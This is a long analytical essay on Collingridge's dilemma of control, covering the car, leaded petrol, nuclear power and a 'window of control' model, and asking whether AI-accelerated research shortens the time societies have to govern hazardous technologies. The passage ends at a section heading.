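# The Collingridge dilemma of control when AI speeds up innovation

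## The dilemma of control as Collingridge stated it

The Collingridge dilemma concerns when a society can steer a technology away from harm. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they know too little about its effects to say what they should change. Once the effects are clear, so many people, firms and other technologies depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described this "dilemma of control" in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. It has become a standard reference in technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society. The dilemma depends on how much time people have between learning of a harm and losing the chance to prevent it, so it matters more now that artificial intelligence (AI) is speeding up research in biotechnology, materials and weapons.

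### The book and its two conditions

Collingridge worked in the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston in Birmingham and published from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, calls him an obscure academic whose book nevertheless set the tone of many later debates. Collingridge's evidence came mainly from the 1960s and 1970s. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reports that he drew on nuclear power, major sources of air and water pollution, and the longer history of the motor car.

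In the preface, Collingridge called whether we can control our technology one of the most pressing questions of the time. He had more than state regulation in mind. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) interpret his "social control" as the scope for people usually left out of technical decisions to shape a technology's direction, against the interests already committed to one course.

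Collingridge starts from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know that the technology has or will have such effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, when people can still control the technology, they do not know enough about the harm to justify controlling it. Once the harm is plain to see, control has become "costly and slow".

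Collingridge qualified his claim in three ways. He wrote that control is difficult and often impossible, which allows for some successes. He required knowledge good enough to *warrant* control, so a vague early suspicion does not refute him. And he described late control as costly and slow, which does not make it hopeless. Most readers know the dilemma from another sentence in the book, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", which omits these qualifications.

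### The motor car in 1908 and today

The worked example is the car. In 1908 a government or a manufacturer could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but no one could have said which changes to make. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, lists some of the effects that followed: air pollution, lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources and changes in social life. By the time Collingridge wrote, these harms were well known, but the car had become very hard to change. ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018), a case study from Australia's learned academies, attributes the lock-in to mass adoption and to the roads, car parks and repair facilities built to support cars.

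People at the time did worry about the dust from cars. In May 1906 the member for Knutsford asked in Parliament about the damage that dust from motor traffic was doing to farmers in Cheshire and elsewhere. Hansard (1906) records that John Burns, the minister responsible, replied that local bodies kept sending him resolutions on the subject and that he was passing them to the Royal Commission on Motor Cars. Hansard (1906) also records that a member from Kent raised the danger to health in July and received much the same answer. In the trade press, Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* printed a motoring official's view that dust was the chief cause of feeling against the car.

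So people can pay attention to a technology's early harms and still not foresee the later ones. Parliament knew that dust was a problem, received a stream of complaints about it and had a commission to study them. But even a complete cure for dust would have done nothing about exhaust fumes or dependence on oil.

Lead is a more awkward case for Collingridge. Nobody could have predicted that harm from the car of 1908, because the United States settled on leaded petrol only in 1925. But the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts a warning from the 1920s, before the fuel had spread. Yandell Henderson, professor of physiology at Yale, told a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease, and that the poisoning would come on gradually. Leaded petrol went ahead anyway, so control failed even though some knowledge arrived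 while change was still fairly easy.

Collingridge could reply that a disputed forecast does not yet warrant control, and experts did dispute this one. Genus and Stirling describe how the findings of one dominant authority on lead in the 1930s led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Still, the episode shows that who has the authority to declare a harm "known" can matter as much as when the evidence appears. Collingridge later supervised a thesis in his own department on the policy options for lead in petrol (McEvoy, 1979).

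### The argument as a constructive dilemma

Collingridge called his difficulty a dilemma but never wrote it out as one. Croy does it for him, using the form that logicians call a constructive dilemma, in which two alternatives exhaust the possibilities and each leads somewhere unwelcome. In paraphrase, with the names that later writers give to the two halves:

- Premise 1 (the alternatives): people try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to the consequences as they unfold.
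- Premise 2 (the information problem): if they rely on early prediction, the attempt fails, because the predictions are unreliable.
- Premise 3 (the power problem): if they wait and react, the attempt fails, because the developed technology has become rigid.
- Conclusion: the attempt fails, either through unreliable prediction or through rigidity.

The argument's form is valid, because "C or D" follows from "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then D". Anyone who thinks societies can control their technologies therefore has to reject one of the premises, or at least allow exceptions to it.

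The information problem is that people cannot foresee a technology's harms early on well enough to justify controlling it. For example, Sollie points out in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* that the internet's predecessor, ARPANET, was meant only to move academic and military information, but turned into a worldwide network for everything else. Even a thorough review of ARPANET's social effects would not have covered the uses that came later.

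The power problem is that an established technology is expensive, slow or politically hard to change. A country that wanted a safer electric plug would have to replace the sockets in every home and the plug on every appliance. The cause is entrenchment, the process by which other technologies, investments and interests come to depend on a technology and make it harder to change. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009) gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, a layout that dates from mechanical typewriters and is still used on computers.

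The conclusion is false if it is taken to hold without exception. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes that history refutes this extreme version, because industrial democracies have cut many known environmental burdens and limited the risks of many new technologies since the 1970s. Since the argument is valid, some premise must be false in those cases. This is a stronger objection to Croy's premises than to Collingridge, whose own wording allowed for exceptions.

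Croy thinks the weak point is Premise 1, because knowledge of most technologies comes by degrees, so a society need not choose between guessing at the start and reacting at the end. In 1990 nobody could foresee everything that would follow from electric cars, but people could forecast their effects far better than anyone had forecast those of the car in 1908, when cars were new. Sollie also denies that Collingridge's problem is a true dilemma. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that the argument rests on assumptions about time as well as about knowledge and power, and that Collingridge was not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late".

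That vagueness matters because people can both know about a harm and do something about it only if the early period of ignorance ends before the late period of rigidity begins. As Croy says, whether this happens for a given technology is an empirical question.

### Why better prediction was no way out

Collingridge thought that most attempts to solve the dilemma had taken the natural approach of working on Premise 2 through better forecasting, and that they were bound to fail.

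Collingridge criticized Bayesian decision theory, a method for choosing under uncertainty. The decision-maker lists the possible outcomes, gives each one a probability and a value, and picks the action with the highest expected value. The expected value of an action *a* is the sum of p(*s*) × u(*a*, *s*) over all outcomes *s*, where p is the probability and u the value. The method suits an insurer with long records of house fires. Collingridge held that early choices about a new technology are decisions under ignorance, in which nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. The sum is then missing terms, and estimating the remaining terms more carefully does not supply them. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* gives the first iPhone as an example. At its launch, people could speculate about some of its effects but could not quantify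 them, and other effects had not occurred to anyone.

This position drew on Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Popper argued that no amount of evidence can establish a theory as true, and that science advances by exposing its theories to tests they might fail. Collingridge extended this view, called fallibilism, from theories to decisions. He held that no decision is ever fully justified, so a government that waits for a forecast sound enough to justify its policy will wait forever. He called his opponents "justificationist". Genus and Stirling explain that justificationists count only a fully justified decision as rational, which creates pressure to play down uncertainty and ignorance, or to reduce them to a set of probabilities that looks more reliable than it is.

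Croy notices that Collingridge used the word "ignorance" in two ways. In formal decision theory, it means that nobody can know every possible future state of the world, and this ignorance is permanent. In the discussion of actual technologies, it means that nobody can predict the consequences well enough to warrant control. Premise 2 depends on this second kind of ignorance, which varies from one technology to the next and shrinks with experience. A forecast can be fallible, as Popper would insist, and still be good enough to act on. Collingridge's philosophy therefore gives him a strong case against anyone who claims certainty about a new technology, but a much weaker one against someone who claims only to know a little, early enough to be useful.

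Researchers still try to predict a technology's effects early, the approach Collingridge rejected. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes, as one way out of the dilemma, predicting as early as possible the futures a technology might bring, including which regulations people in those futures would accept.

Collingridge's own answer was corrigibility, by which he meant how quickly and cheaply people can discover and correct a mistaken decision. AI-safety researchers use the same word to describe an AI system's acceptance of correction. Since mistakes are bound to happen, Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer the options whose mistakes would be easiest to correct. His advice therefore addresses Premise 3.

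### The pacing problem and the precautionary principle

Writers often merge the dilemma with the pacing problem, which is that law changes more slowly than technology. The term is well established in legal scholarship, and *Addressing the Pacing Problem* (Marchant, 2011) is the conclusion to a whole volume on the subject. Larry Downes stated the idea as a general law in a 2009 book: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally".

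Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center of George Mason University, went further in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). He argued that the dilemma is in a sense simply a restatement of the pacing problem, which he had described a week earlier in The Bridge (2018). He thinks the dilemma puts more stress on social causes, such as how fast citizens take up new tools and come to expect better ones, and implies a remedy, which is to control technologies pre-emptively while they are young. Thierer distrusts that remedy and was writing for a blog whose declared purpose is to keep politicians' hands off the internet, but his claim about the two problems should be tested on its own merits.

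A legislature that could pass a sound law in an afternoon and enforce it the next morning would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the information problem and the power problem. In 1908, it would not have known that exhaust fumes called for a law. Judging by Hansard, it would probably have passed a good law about dust instead. If it had turned against the car in 1980, it would have faced the same roads, the same distances between home and work, and the same workers in the car plants as a slower legislature.

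The law can also lag when the information problem is slight. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes pollutants whose workings were well understood but which the law was slow to control, with millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone began to clean them up. Legal lag and the information problem are therefore distinct, since each can occur without the other.

Thierer is partly right, though. Once people know of a harm, the technology becomes more entrenched with every year the law takes to respond, so slow institutions make the power problem worse. A faster legislature would control some technologies in time that a slower one would not, but only those whose harms were already known.

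The precautionary principle is a rule for action. In the strong form that Thierer attacks, society should curtail or forbid an innovation until its developers prove that it will do no harm. Under the milder form in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Collingridge's dilemma is a claim about why control is hard, and a person can accept it while rejecting either form of the principle.

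Thierer presents the strong principle as the solution that scholars of technology prefer. It fits Collingridge's philosophy badly, because requiring proof of safety means requiring justification in advance, which he believed nobody could supply. The two positions may differ less in practice, since Liebert and Schmidt warn that applying Collingridge's own criteria strictly could end the development of new technologies.

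### How later writers use the dilemma

Genus and Stirling compared Collingridge's books with the literature on responsible innovation, a movement in research policy that urges scientists and their funders to think about the effects of their work in advance. They found that writers in this field constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the argument around it. This is the judgement of two specialists reading one field, and they don't count how many citing works go deeper. The neglected topics they list include competition that narrows the range of options, the dogmatism of experts who work for large organisations, and the drawbacks of technologies that come in very large units with long lead times. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners add supply in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the extra supply, and demand grows as a result.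 These accounts explain how institutions make their own mistakes hard to correct, which the two-line version of the dilemma leaves out.

Some papers that cite Collingridge leave out part of his argument. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* summarises the dilemma as people being unable to control technologies once these are well developed, which omits the information problem. *The Science Fiction Science Method* cites him and then recommends early prediction, without mentioning in that passage that he thought it was bound to fail. Others read him more closely. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) notes that he did not consider the dilemma insurmountable and that he wanted forms of governance able to adapt to new evidence. Genus and Stirling criticise him for never saying how to decide which people a technology affects,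 or how those people could gain real influence over it when powerful interests stand in the way.

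## The window of control, and the argument that AI closes it

Read strictly, the dilemma of control means that people can never both know of a technology's harm and still prevent it. That is too strong, and if it were true, Collingridge's own remedy would not work, because it helps only people who already have some foresight. He wanted decisions to be corrigible, which costs money because someone has to watch for errors, bear the damage while they last and pay to correct them. Croy, who held that knowledge of most technologies comes by degrees, points out that nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody knew that the fumes would need monitoring. A developer who knows nothing about the consequences has no reason to prefer a corrigible design. A developer who knows a little can spread money across several designs, some of them corrigible, and narrow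 the choice as predictions improve.

### Knowledge and control as separate conditions

The ability to act on knowledge also comes by degrees, and it need not rise or fall with the knowledge. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, bases *Social Control of Technological Risks* on this point. He distinguishes knowing what the risks are, which activities affect them and how, from the conditions for control, which are technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. From some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, he identifies three types of risk that societies have managed fairly well and three that they have struggled much more to manage. He warns that the types overlap and do not cover every case.

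Most of the successes involve a new technology with a familiar mechanism of harm. If a factory burns coal, chemists already know what it will emit, even if its product is new. As Parson puts it, disruptive innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table". Regulators still start late, and supporters of controls often lose at first. They tend to win later, once the pollution has grown too large to dismiss and engineers have shown that cleaner methods work. Parson adds that this delay is tolerable only if nature does not collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

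Reactors, airliners and power grids have turned out well for a different reason. Engineers know too little about their worst failures, because these are rare and have complex causes. But the operators are competent and fairly few, and designers can layer safety systems until caution is part of the equipment and the daily routine. Parson calls this embedded precaution.

Parson's remaining examples of successful control involve risks that scientists create through their research. So little was known about these risks that experts disagreed about whether the first recombinant DNA experiments, work to make lethal flu viruses spread between mammals, or collisions of heavy nuclei in new particle accelerators could cause a catastrophe at all. But control was unusually easy, because public funders could attach conditions to their funding and small networks of researchers could argue the matter out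 among themselves. The flu case was unfinished when Parson wrote, because an American moratorium on funding the work was still in force. He also concedes that the risk assessments may have been closer to ritual than to science, and that humanity may have been lucky.

Nearly all the most bitter environmental disputes of the past half century are hard cases, and they began when somebody discovered a new mechanism of harm. These discoveries included smog from car exhaust in the 1950s, ozone damage from chlorofluorocarbons in the 1970s, and hormone-disrupting chemicals in the 1990s. Each time, the product was already in wide use, and genuine scientific doubt about the new claim mixed with advocacy from the industries it threatened. Parson expects a new mechanism to predict delay better than a new technology does, so a novel product may be easier to govern than an old one with an undiscovered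 effect.

Risks that depend on how people respond to a technology are also hard to manage, because laboratory tests can't reveal them in advance. For example, drivers who look at their smartphones make roads less safe, and cheap climate engineering might weaken the political will to cut emissions. Parson's last type is technology with a name but no clear boundary, such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology or artificial intelligence. A law that targets such a technology by name can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work, and researchers can work around it, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning.

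### Civil nuclear power as a counterexample

Parson's main evidence against the strict dilemma is civil nuclear power, which he says Collingridge considered the strongest case for it. In the 1970s nuclear power was the standard example of a catastrophic risk that nobody could assess or manage. Parson counts no projected deaths from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. He puts public deaths from the radiation released at Fukushima in 2011 at roughly zero, though about fifty old or ill people died because of the evacuation. Chernobyl killed around 35 people soon after the accident in 1986, and he cites a projection of about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. For comparison, he gives an estimate that air pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010.

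Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* puts Chernobyl's likely total at 300 to 500 deaths, below Parson's figure, with fewer than 100 confirmed. For Fukushima, the calculations in Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* use 2,314 deaths, far above Parson's figure. By either set of numbers, the two accidents together killed fewer people than American coal did in that one year.

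A low death toll is still weak evidence of good management when the feared event is rare. Parson grants this himself: "A few decades might not be long enough to tell." Some arithmetic shows how weak the evidence is. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2023), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, analysed 216 nuclear accidents and incidents. They estimated that, with 388 reactors in operation, there is a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of going thirty years without such an event is between 71% and 87%. A quiet generation is therefore likely even if their estimate is right, and likelier still if the real risk is much lower, so it does little to separate the two possibilities. (They measured severity in dollars, so an event of that size need not kill many people.)

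Precaution can also fail after decades of success, because it depends on conditions outside the plant. The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine lost its last external power line on 25 November 2026. This was its 28th loss of outside power during the war, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). Emergency diesel generators took over, as the designers intended, but they need fuel, and the plant reported a delivery on 1 December that was reportedly the first since March. Earlier in November, dips in the grid had also started backup generators at several facilities around Chernobyl, according to *"Nuclear safety" warning as strikes cause Chernobyl power reductions* (Cook, 2026).

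Governments can also loosen precaution deliberately. In July 2026 the American nuclear regulator proposed dropping a fifty-year-old rule that requires operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", as well as below the legal limit. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, describes the proposal as part of a drive to expand nuclear power, partly to meet demand from AI data centres. The dose limits would stay, and the regulator's chairman denies that the agency is lowering safety standards.

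Nuclear power shows that people can sometimes control a technology they understand poorly, but it gives less reason to think they can control one that spreads quickly. Reactors take years to build and stand in known places, so inspectors can find them and engineers can learn from one before many others are running.

### Defining the window

Parson's framework deals with how much people know and how much they can do. For control to work, the two must also overlap in time, and for long enough that somebody can act. Count the years from a technology's first working demonstration, and let

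- *k* be the date when people know the hazard well enough to act on it;
- *c* be the date when control stops being feasible;
- *R* be the response time, the number of years that institutions need to get from a credible warning to a control that works.

The window of control is *W* = *c* − *k*. Control succeeds if *W* is at least *R*.

The strict reading of the dilemma implies that *W* is never above zero. Collingridge's own wording is more guarded and fits a milder claim, that *W* is often smaller than *R*. Croy reports that Collingridge already took response time into account, since he considered a system easy to control when its controller can respond to an error quickly and loses little in the meantime.

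All three quantities involve judgement. The value of *k* depends on how much proof people demand. For leaded petrol, it falls in the 1920s if Yandell Henderson's warning was enough to act on, and much later if it was not. For the car, *c* arrived through entrenchment. For a hazard that needs no wide use, such as a pathogen that others can make from a published method, *c* is the point after which nobody can withdraw it. The European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass, according to *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Passing a law is only part of the response time, *R*, which runs until the control works.

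### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a chemist demonstrates a new industrial coating in year 0. In year 10, doctors establish that it is harmful, and manufacturers can no longer do without it from year 30. The window of control is therefore 20 years. Regulators need 8 years to bring in an effective restriction, so they succeed with 12 years to spare. The table shows what happens when AI makes some of these processes ten times faster.

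| Case | *k* | *c* | *W* | *R* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 30 | 20 | 8 | Control succeeds |
| AI divides *k* and *c* by 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | Control fails |
| AI divides *c* by 10, but harm shows only after ten years of exposure | 10 | 3 | −7 | 8 | Control fails |
| AI divides all three by 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | Control succeeds |
| AI divides *c* by 10, and the warning comes before the demonstration | −5 | 3 | 8 | 8 | Control just succeeds |

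When AI speeds up knowledge and entrenchment by the same factor *s*, the window is 20/*s* years. This is at least as long as the eight-year response time only if *s* is 2.5 or less, so control can fail at a speed-up far below ten.

Now suppose the coating causes a disease that appears only after ten years of exposure, no matter how good the software is. AI still brings *c* forward to year 3, so the window is 3 − 10 = −7 years. Faster regulators would not help, because even an immediate ban in year 10 would come seven years too late. The tolerable speed-up is also smaller than before. The window becomes shorter than the response time once *s* passes about 1.7, and it disappears at *s* = 3. If *c* stays at year 3 and *R* at 8 years, restoring an eight-year window would require a warning in year −5, five years before the first demonstration. Such a warning would have to come from theory or from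 existing knowledge of similar substances.

Speeding up *k* and *c* equally therefore shortens the window but can't close it, since a tenth of a positive number is still positive. In this example, *c* was originally three times *k*, so an uneven speed-up closes the window if AI speeds up entrenchment at least three times as much as it speeds up knowledge.

### Why the speed-up might be uneven

If response time falls by the same factor as everything else, the same events happen sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes this point about history in general, using the example of every process running ten times faster. But human thought, learning and negotiation are hard to speed up, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. The paper therefore uses a different scenario to illustrate asymmetric acceleration, in which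 the past century brought the same technologies but people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

It illustrates the effect of haste on decisions with the Cuban missile crisis, which would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. One recollection cannot establish how institutions generally perform under pressure, but it does show that a faster response may be a worse one. The inequality *W* ≥ *R* does not account for the quality of the response.

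Knowledge of hazards may also lag because AI cannot speed up every kind of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which comes from using a technology on a larger scale, from learning by waiting, which comes with the passage of time. AI could speed up learning by doing if it gets a product to more people sooner, but the effects of ten years of exposure would still take ten years to observe.

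In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a small, long trial and a large, brief one may together reveal less than large-scale use over a long period. If a hundred people used the coating safely for ten years and a million used it safely for one, a rare disease that takes a decade to develop could still go unnoticed. The model also treats every increase in scale as irreversible, which is a stricter assumption than most products warrant. If increases are irreversible, people can keep the option of avoiding a harm only by expanding use slowly enough to learn of it first. Koh and Sanguanmoo also argue that slower expansion gives institutions time to write rules and engineers time to find technical remedies.

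### What the arithmetic leaves out

Control seldom stops being feasible on a particular date. Changing a technology gradually becomes more difficult and expensive, and a frightened public will accept expense and disruption that a comfortable one would refuse, so *c* depends partly on how bad the harm turns out to be. The arithmetic also leaves out any damage done before the control arrives, so a ban that takes effect the day before *c* counts as a success even if thousands of people have already fallen ill.

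Warnings, too, usually come more than once. An early one may be too weak to justify a ban but strong enough for a government to pay for measurements or ask manufacturers for data, so that it is partly ready when the next one comes. Preparation can also begin before any warning. An agency that already has laboratories, inspectors and the legal power to suspend sales has a shorter response time than one that must first ask the legislature for them. In the worked example, cutting *R* from 8 years to 2 would restore control in the second row of the table but not in the third.

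The quantities also affect one another. A moratorium, like the one on early recombinant DNA work, delays *c* while researchers study the hazard. A limit on use can also delay *k*, since some harms appear only through use. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* goes further, arguing that the dilemma is not a universal constant, because it arises from human decisions and institutions. That is plainly true of *R*, partly true of *c*, and less true of *k* when the delay is biological.

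### The argument in numbered premises

With these terms, the argument that AI closes the window runs as follows.

1. AI speeds up hazardous research, and with it the steps from a first demonstration to wide use or easy copying.
2. Knowledge of the hazards does not come early enough to compensate.
3. The power to change course does not last long enough to make up the difference, and response time does not fall enough either.

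Conclusion: the window becomes too short for institutions to use, or vanishes.

The second half of Premise 1 matters because time is measured from the first working demonstration, so research that only produces the demonstration sooner does not change *k* or *c*. If AI found the coating in a week, and factories then took the usual 30 years to depend on it, the window would still be 20 years. The argument therefore depends on AI speeding up what follows the discovery, such as production, adoption or imitation.

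Faster discovery can also do harm through congestion. Suppose that an agency can deal with one new hazard a year and used to receive one every two years. If discoveries come ten times as fast, it receives five a year and its backlog grows by four each year. The agency then takes longer to respond to each new hazard, even though it works as fast as before and none of the technologies spreads any faster.

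Premise 2 looks weakest where the mechanism of harm is familiar, because people may know the hazard before anyone has built the technology, in which case *k* is zero or negative. It looks strongest for new materials and chemicals whose effects take years to appear. Premise 3 depends on who would have to give the technology up. A government can order a domestic manufacturer to stop, but it has much less control over a rival state with a new weapon or strangers who can copy a pathogen. The argument can therefore succeed for some technologies and fail for others, so it has to be made separately for each.

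The argument's two possible conclusions call for different remedies. If the window of control is short but still open, faster institutions can act in time. If it has vanished, they cannot, and people must either learn of the hazard earlier or keep the technology changeable for longer.

### An early version of the argument

In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) made much of this argument before the current generation of AI systems existed. They suggested that AI could speed up science by making researchers more productive, freeing people and money for research, and above all automating parts of the work. Faster progress in biotechnology might then let people with little expertise make dangerous pathogens. Their more speculative example was atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way of building objects from very small parts with atomic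 precision, which might make new weapons easier to produce.

They also argued that faster science would worsen the pacing problem, and they listed several reasons why governance already lags. Developers know more than the officials who oversee them, technology companies can pay higher salaries than governments, and interest groups lobby to keep the arrangements that benefit them. They listed the Collingridge dilemma last, as one cause of legal delay.

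In the terms used here, Clarke and Whittlestone argue for Premise 1 at some length and support Premise 3 with their reasons for slow governance. They give Premise 2 much less attention. They say that anticipating harm is difficult, but in this part of the survey they do not ask whether AI would make it easier. Their leading example, AlphaFold 2, suggests that it might. This AI system, which predicts the shapes of proteins, broke through a problem that had held biologists up for years, and toxicologists could use similar tools to look for harm. The speed-up is even only if such tools bring *k* forward as much as other tools bring *c* forward.

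The image of a closing window has since become common in policy writing. NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, surveys emerging technologies for decision-makers because, it says, the time for setting up good governance is often short. CFG thinks automated research could spread from AI to biotechnology, materials science and energy, and that AI could make some rules obsolete within months. But it also worries that the AI Act was premature and will be difficult to amend. Controls can become entrenched just as technologies can, so a legislature that hurries to act within a short window may find its mistakes hard to correct.

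## How far AI speeds up research, and in which fields

AI closes the window of control only if it speeds up both hazardous research and the steps that take a technology from a first working demonstration to wide use or easy copying. There is now plenty of evidence that AI speeds up reasoning, calculation and design, but much less that it speeds up the later steps.

### A century of progress in a decade

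In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that if developers keep scaling up AI, a century's worth of technological progress will probably arrive within ten years. Their argument starts from measured trends and relies more on forecasts and assumptions as it goes on.

Human research effort, which depends on the number of researchers and their productivity, grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to contribute as much. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, so the number of equally able AI "researchers" that the world can run grows about 25-fold a year. That is an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the growth rate of human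 effort. It does not mean that AI does 600 times as much research.

The next stage is parity, the point at which AI systems together can do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. At 25-fold growth a year, AI that did 1% as much research as people would do 25% as much a year later, and more than six times as much the year after that. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast parity within two decades and possibly within a few years. As evidence they cite a set of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 did little better than guessing on them, and 18 months later the best models beat human experts. They concede that such tests leave out long and poorly defined projects.

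Scientists disagree about when, or whether, AI will carry out whole research projects independently. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, surveyed 528 scientists for its *AI for scientific discovery* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), about 40% thought this would happen by 2030 and about 64% by 2035, while 16% thought it never would.

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume growth rates for AI research effort in the decade after parity. In their conservative scenario, the computing power for training new models stops growing and other improvements slow down. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive scenario, it keeps growing 25-fold a year, which requires AI systems to keep improving their own software. They give such a feedback loop roughly even odds.

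To get from effort to technology, they borrow a model from the economics of growth. Its usual form is

growth rate of technology = θ × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached and θ is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. If β is above zero, new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, which means nearly doubling every year. (It is a coincidence that this number matches the ratio of growth rates.)

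A rough check gives a similar figure. At 4% a year, research effort grows about 50-fold in a century, and all of that growth is required just to keep technology advancing at its present pace. Fitting a century's progress into a decade takes about ten times as much effort again, for a total increase of about 500-fold, and duplicated work pushes the number higher.

Ten-million-fold growth would be far more than enough if research needed only thinking, but research also needs experiments, equipment and people to handle them. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase in effort, which their conservative scenario still exceeds a thousand times over. The size of that allowance is another assumption, and the weakest part of the argument. Extra thinking can't finish a ten-year experiment in one year, so raising the amount of thinking required is the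 wrong way to represent the obstacle.

### Asymmetric acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pace by imagining the developments of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years, starting in 1925. In their scenario, pilots first cross the Pacific nonstop in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. If political events sped up equally, the Second World War would last about seven months.

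In their example of asymmetric acceleration, technology speeds up tenfold but human thought does not, as if people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of their usual waking time to understand each invention, argue about it and write rules for it.

AI would speed up research more in some fields than in others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology. A thousand copies of an AI system can try a thousand approaches to a proof at once, using only computers. Gains should be smaller in particle physics, where a new result may need an expensive machine, and in drug development, where doctors have to give patients the drug and wait to see its effects.

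MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow experiments would not prevent a century of progress in a decade. Overall progress is an average across fields, so enough of it could come from mathematics, computing and simulation even if medicine did not advance. In experimental fields, AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the rest to yield more. The potential rewards would also attract money for more laboratories and, later, for robots to work in them.

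The point about averages is sound, but it adds little to the argument about control, because if most of the progress took place in mathematics, hazardous new chemicals might arrive at about their old rate. The other replies matter more, and their strength varies by field. Simulation, for instance, works best where data are plentiful. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that simulating larger and more complex experiments requires more complex models, and that the data to train such models are hard to obtain.

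### From invention to everyday use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the opposing case a month later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that normal does not mean mundane or predictable.

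"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes four stages through which AI comes to affect society. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products, and use spreads through the economy by diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention need not bring faster diffusion. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example from programming. Language models came first, then code editors built on them, and then individuals used the editors to make simple apps.

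Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about AI itself, but an invention made with AI's help has to pass through similar stages. If AI found a better battery material in a week, engineers would still have to make it in bulk, manufacturers would have to rebuild their production lines, and carmakers would have to design cars around the new battery.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI a transformative technology but still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. They object to the prediction, common among the heads of AI companies, that a century of progress will fit into the next few years, because they think it assumes that superintelligent AI will remove every later obstacle. That criticism only partly applies to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who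 discuss the obstacles at some length and argue that these are too small to matter.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, products would become entrenched later, leaving more time to control them. But regulators work in organisations too, so the same slowness would keep their response times long. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against hazards that can cause harm without wide use.

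### How the slowest task limits the whole

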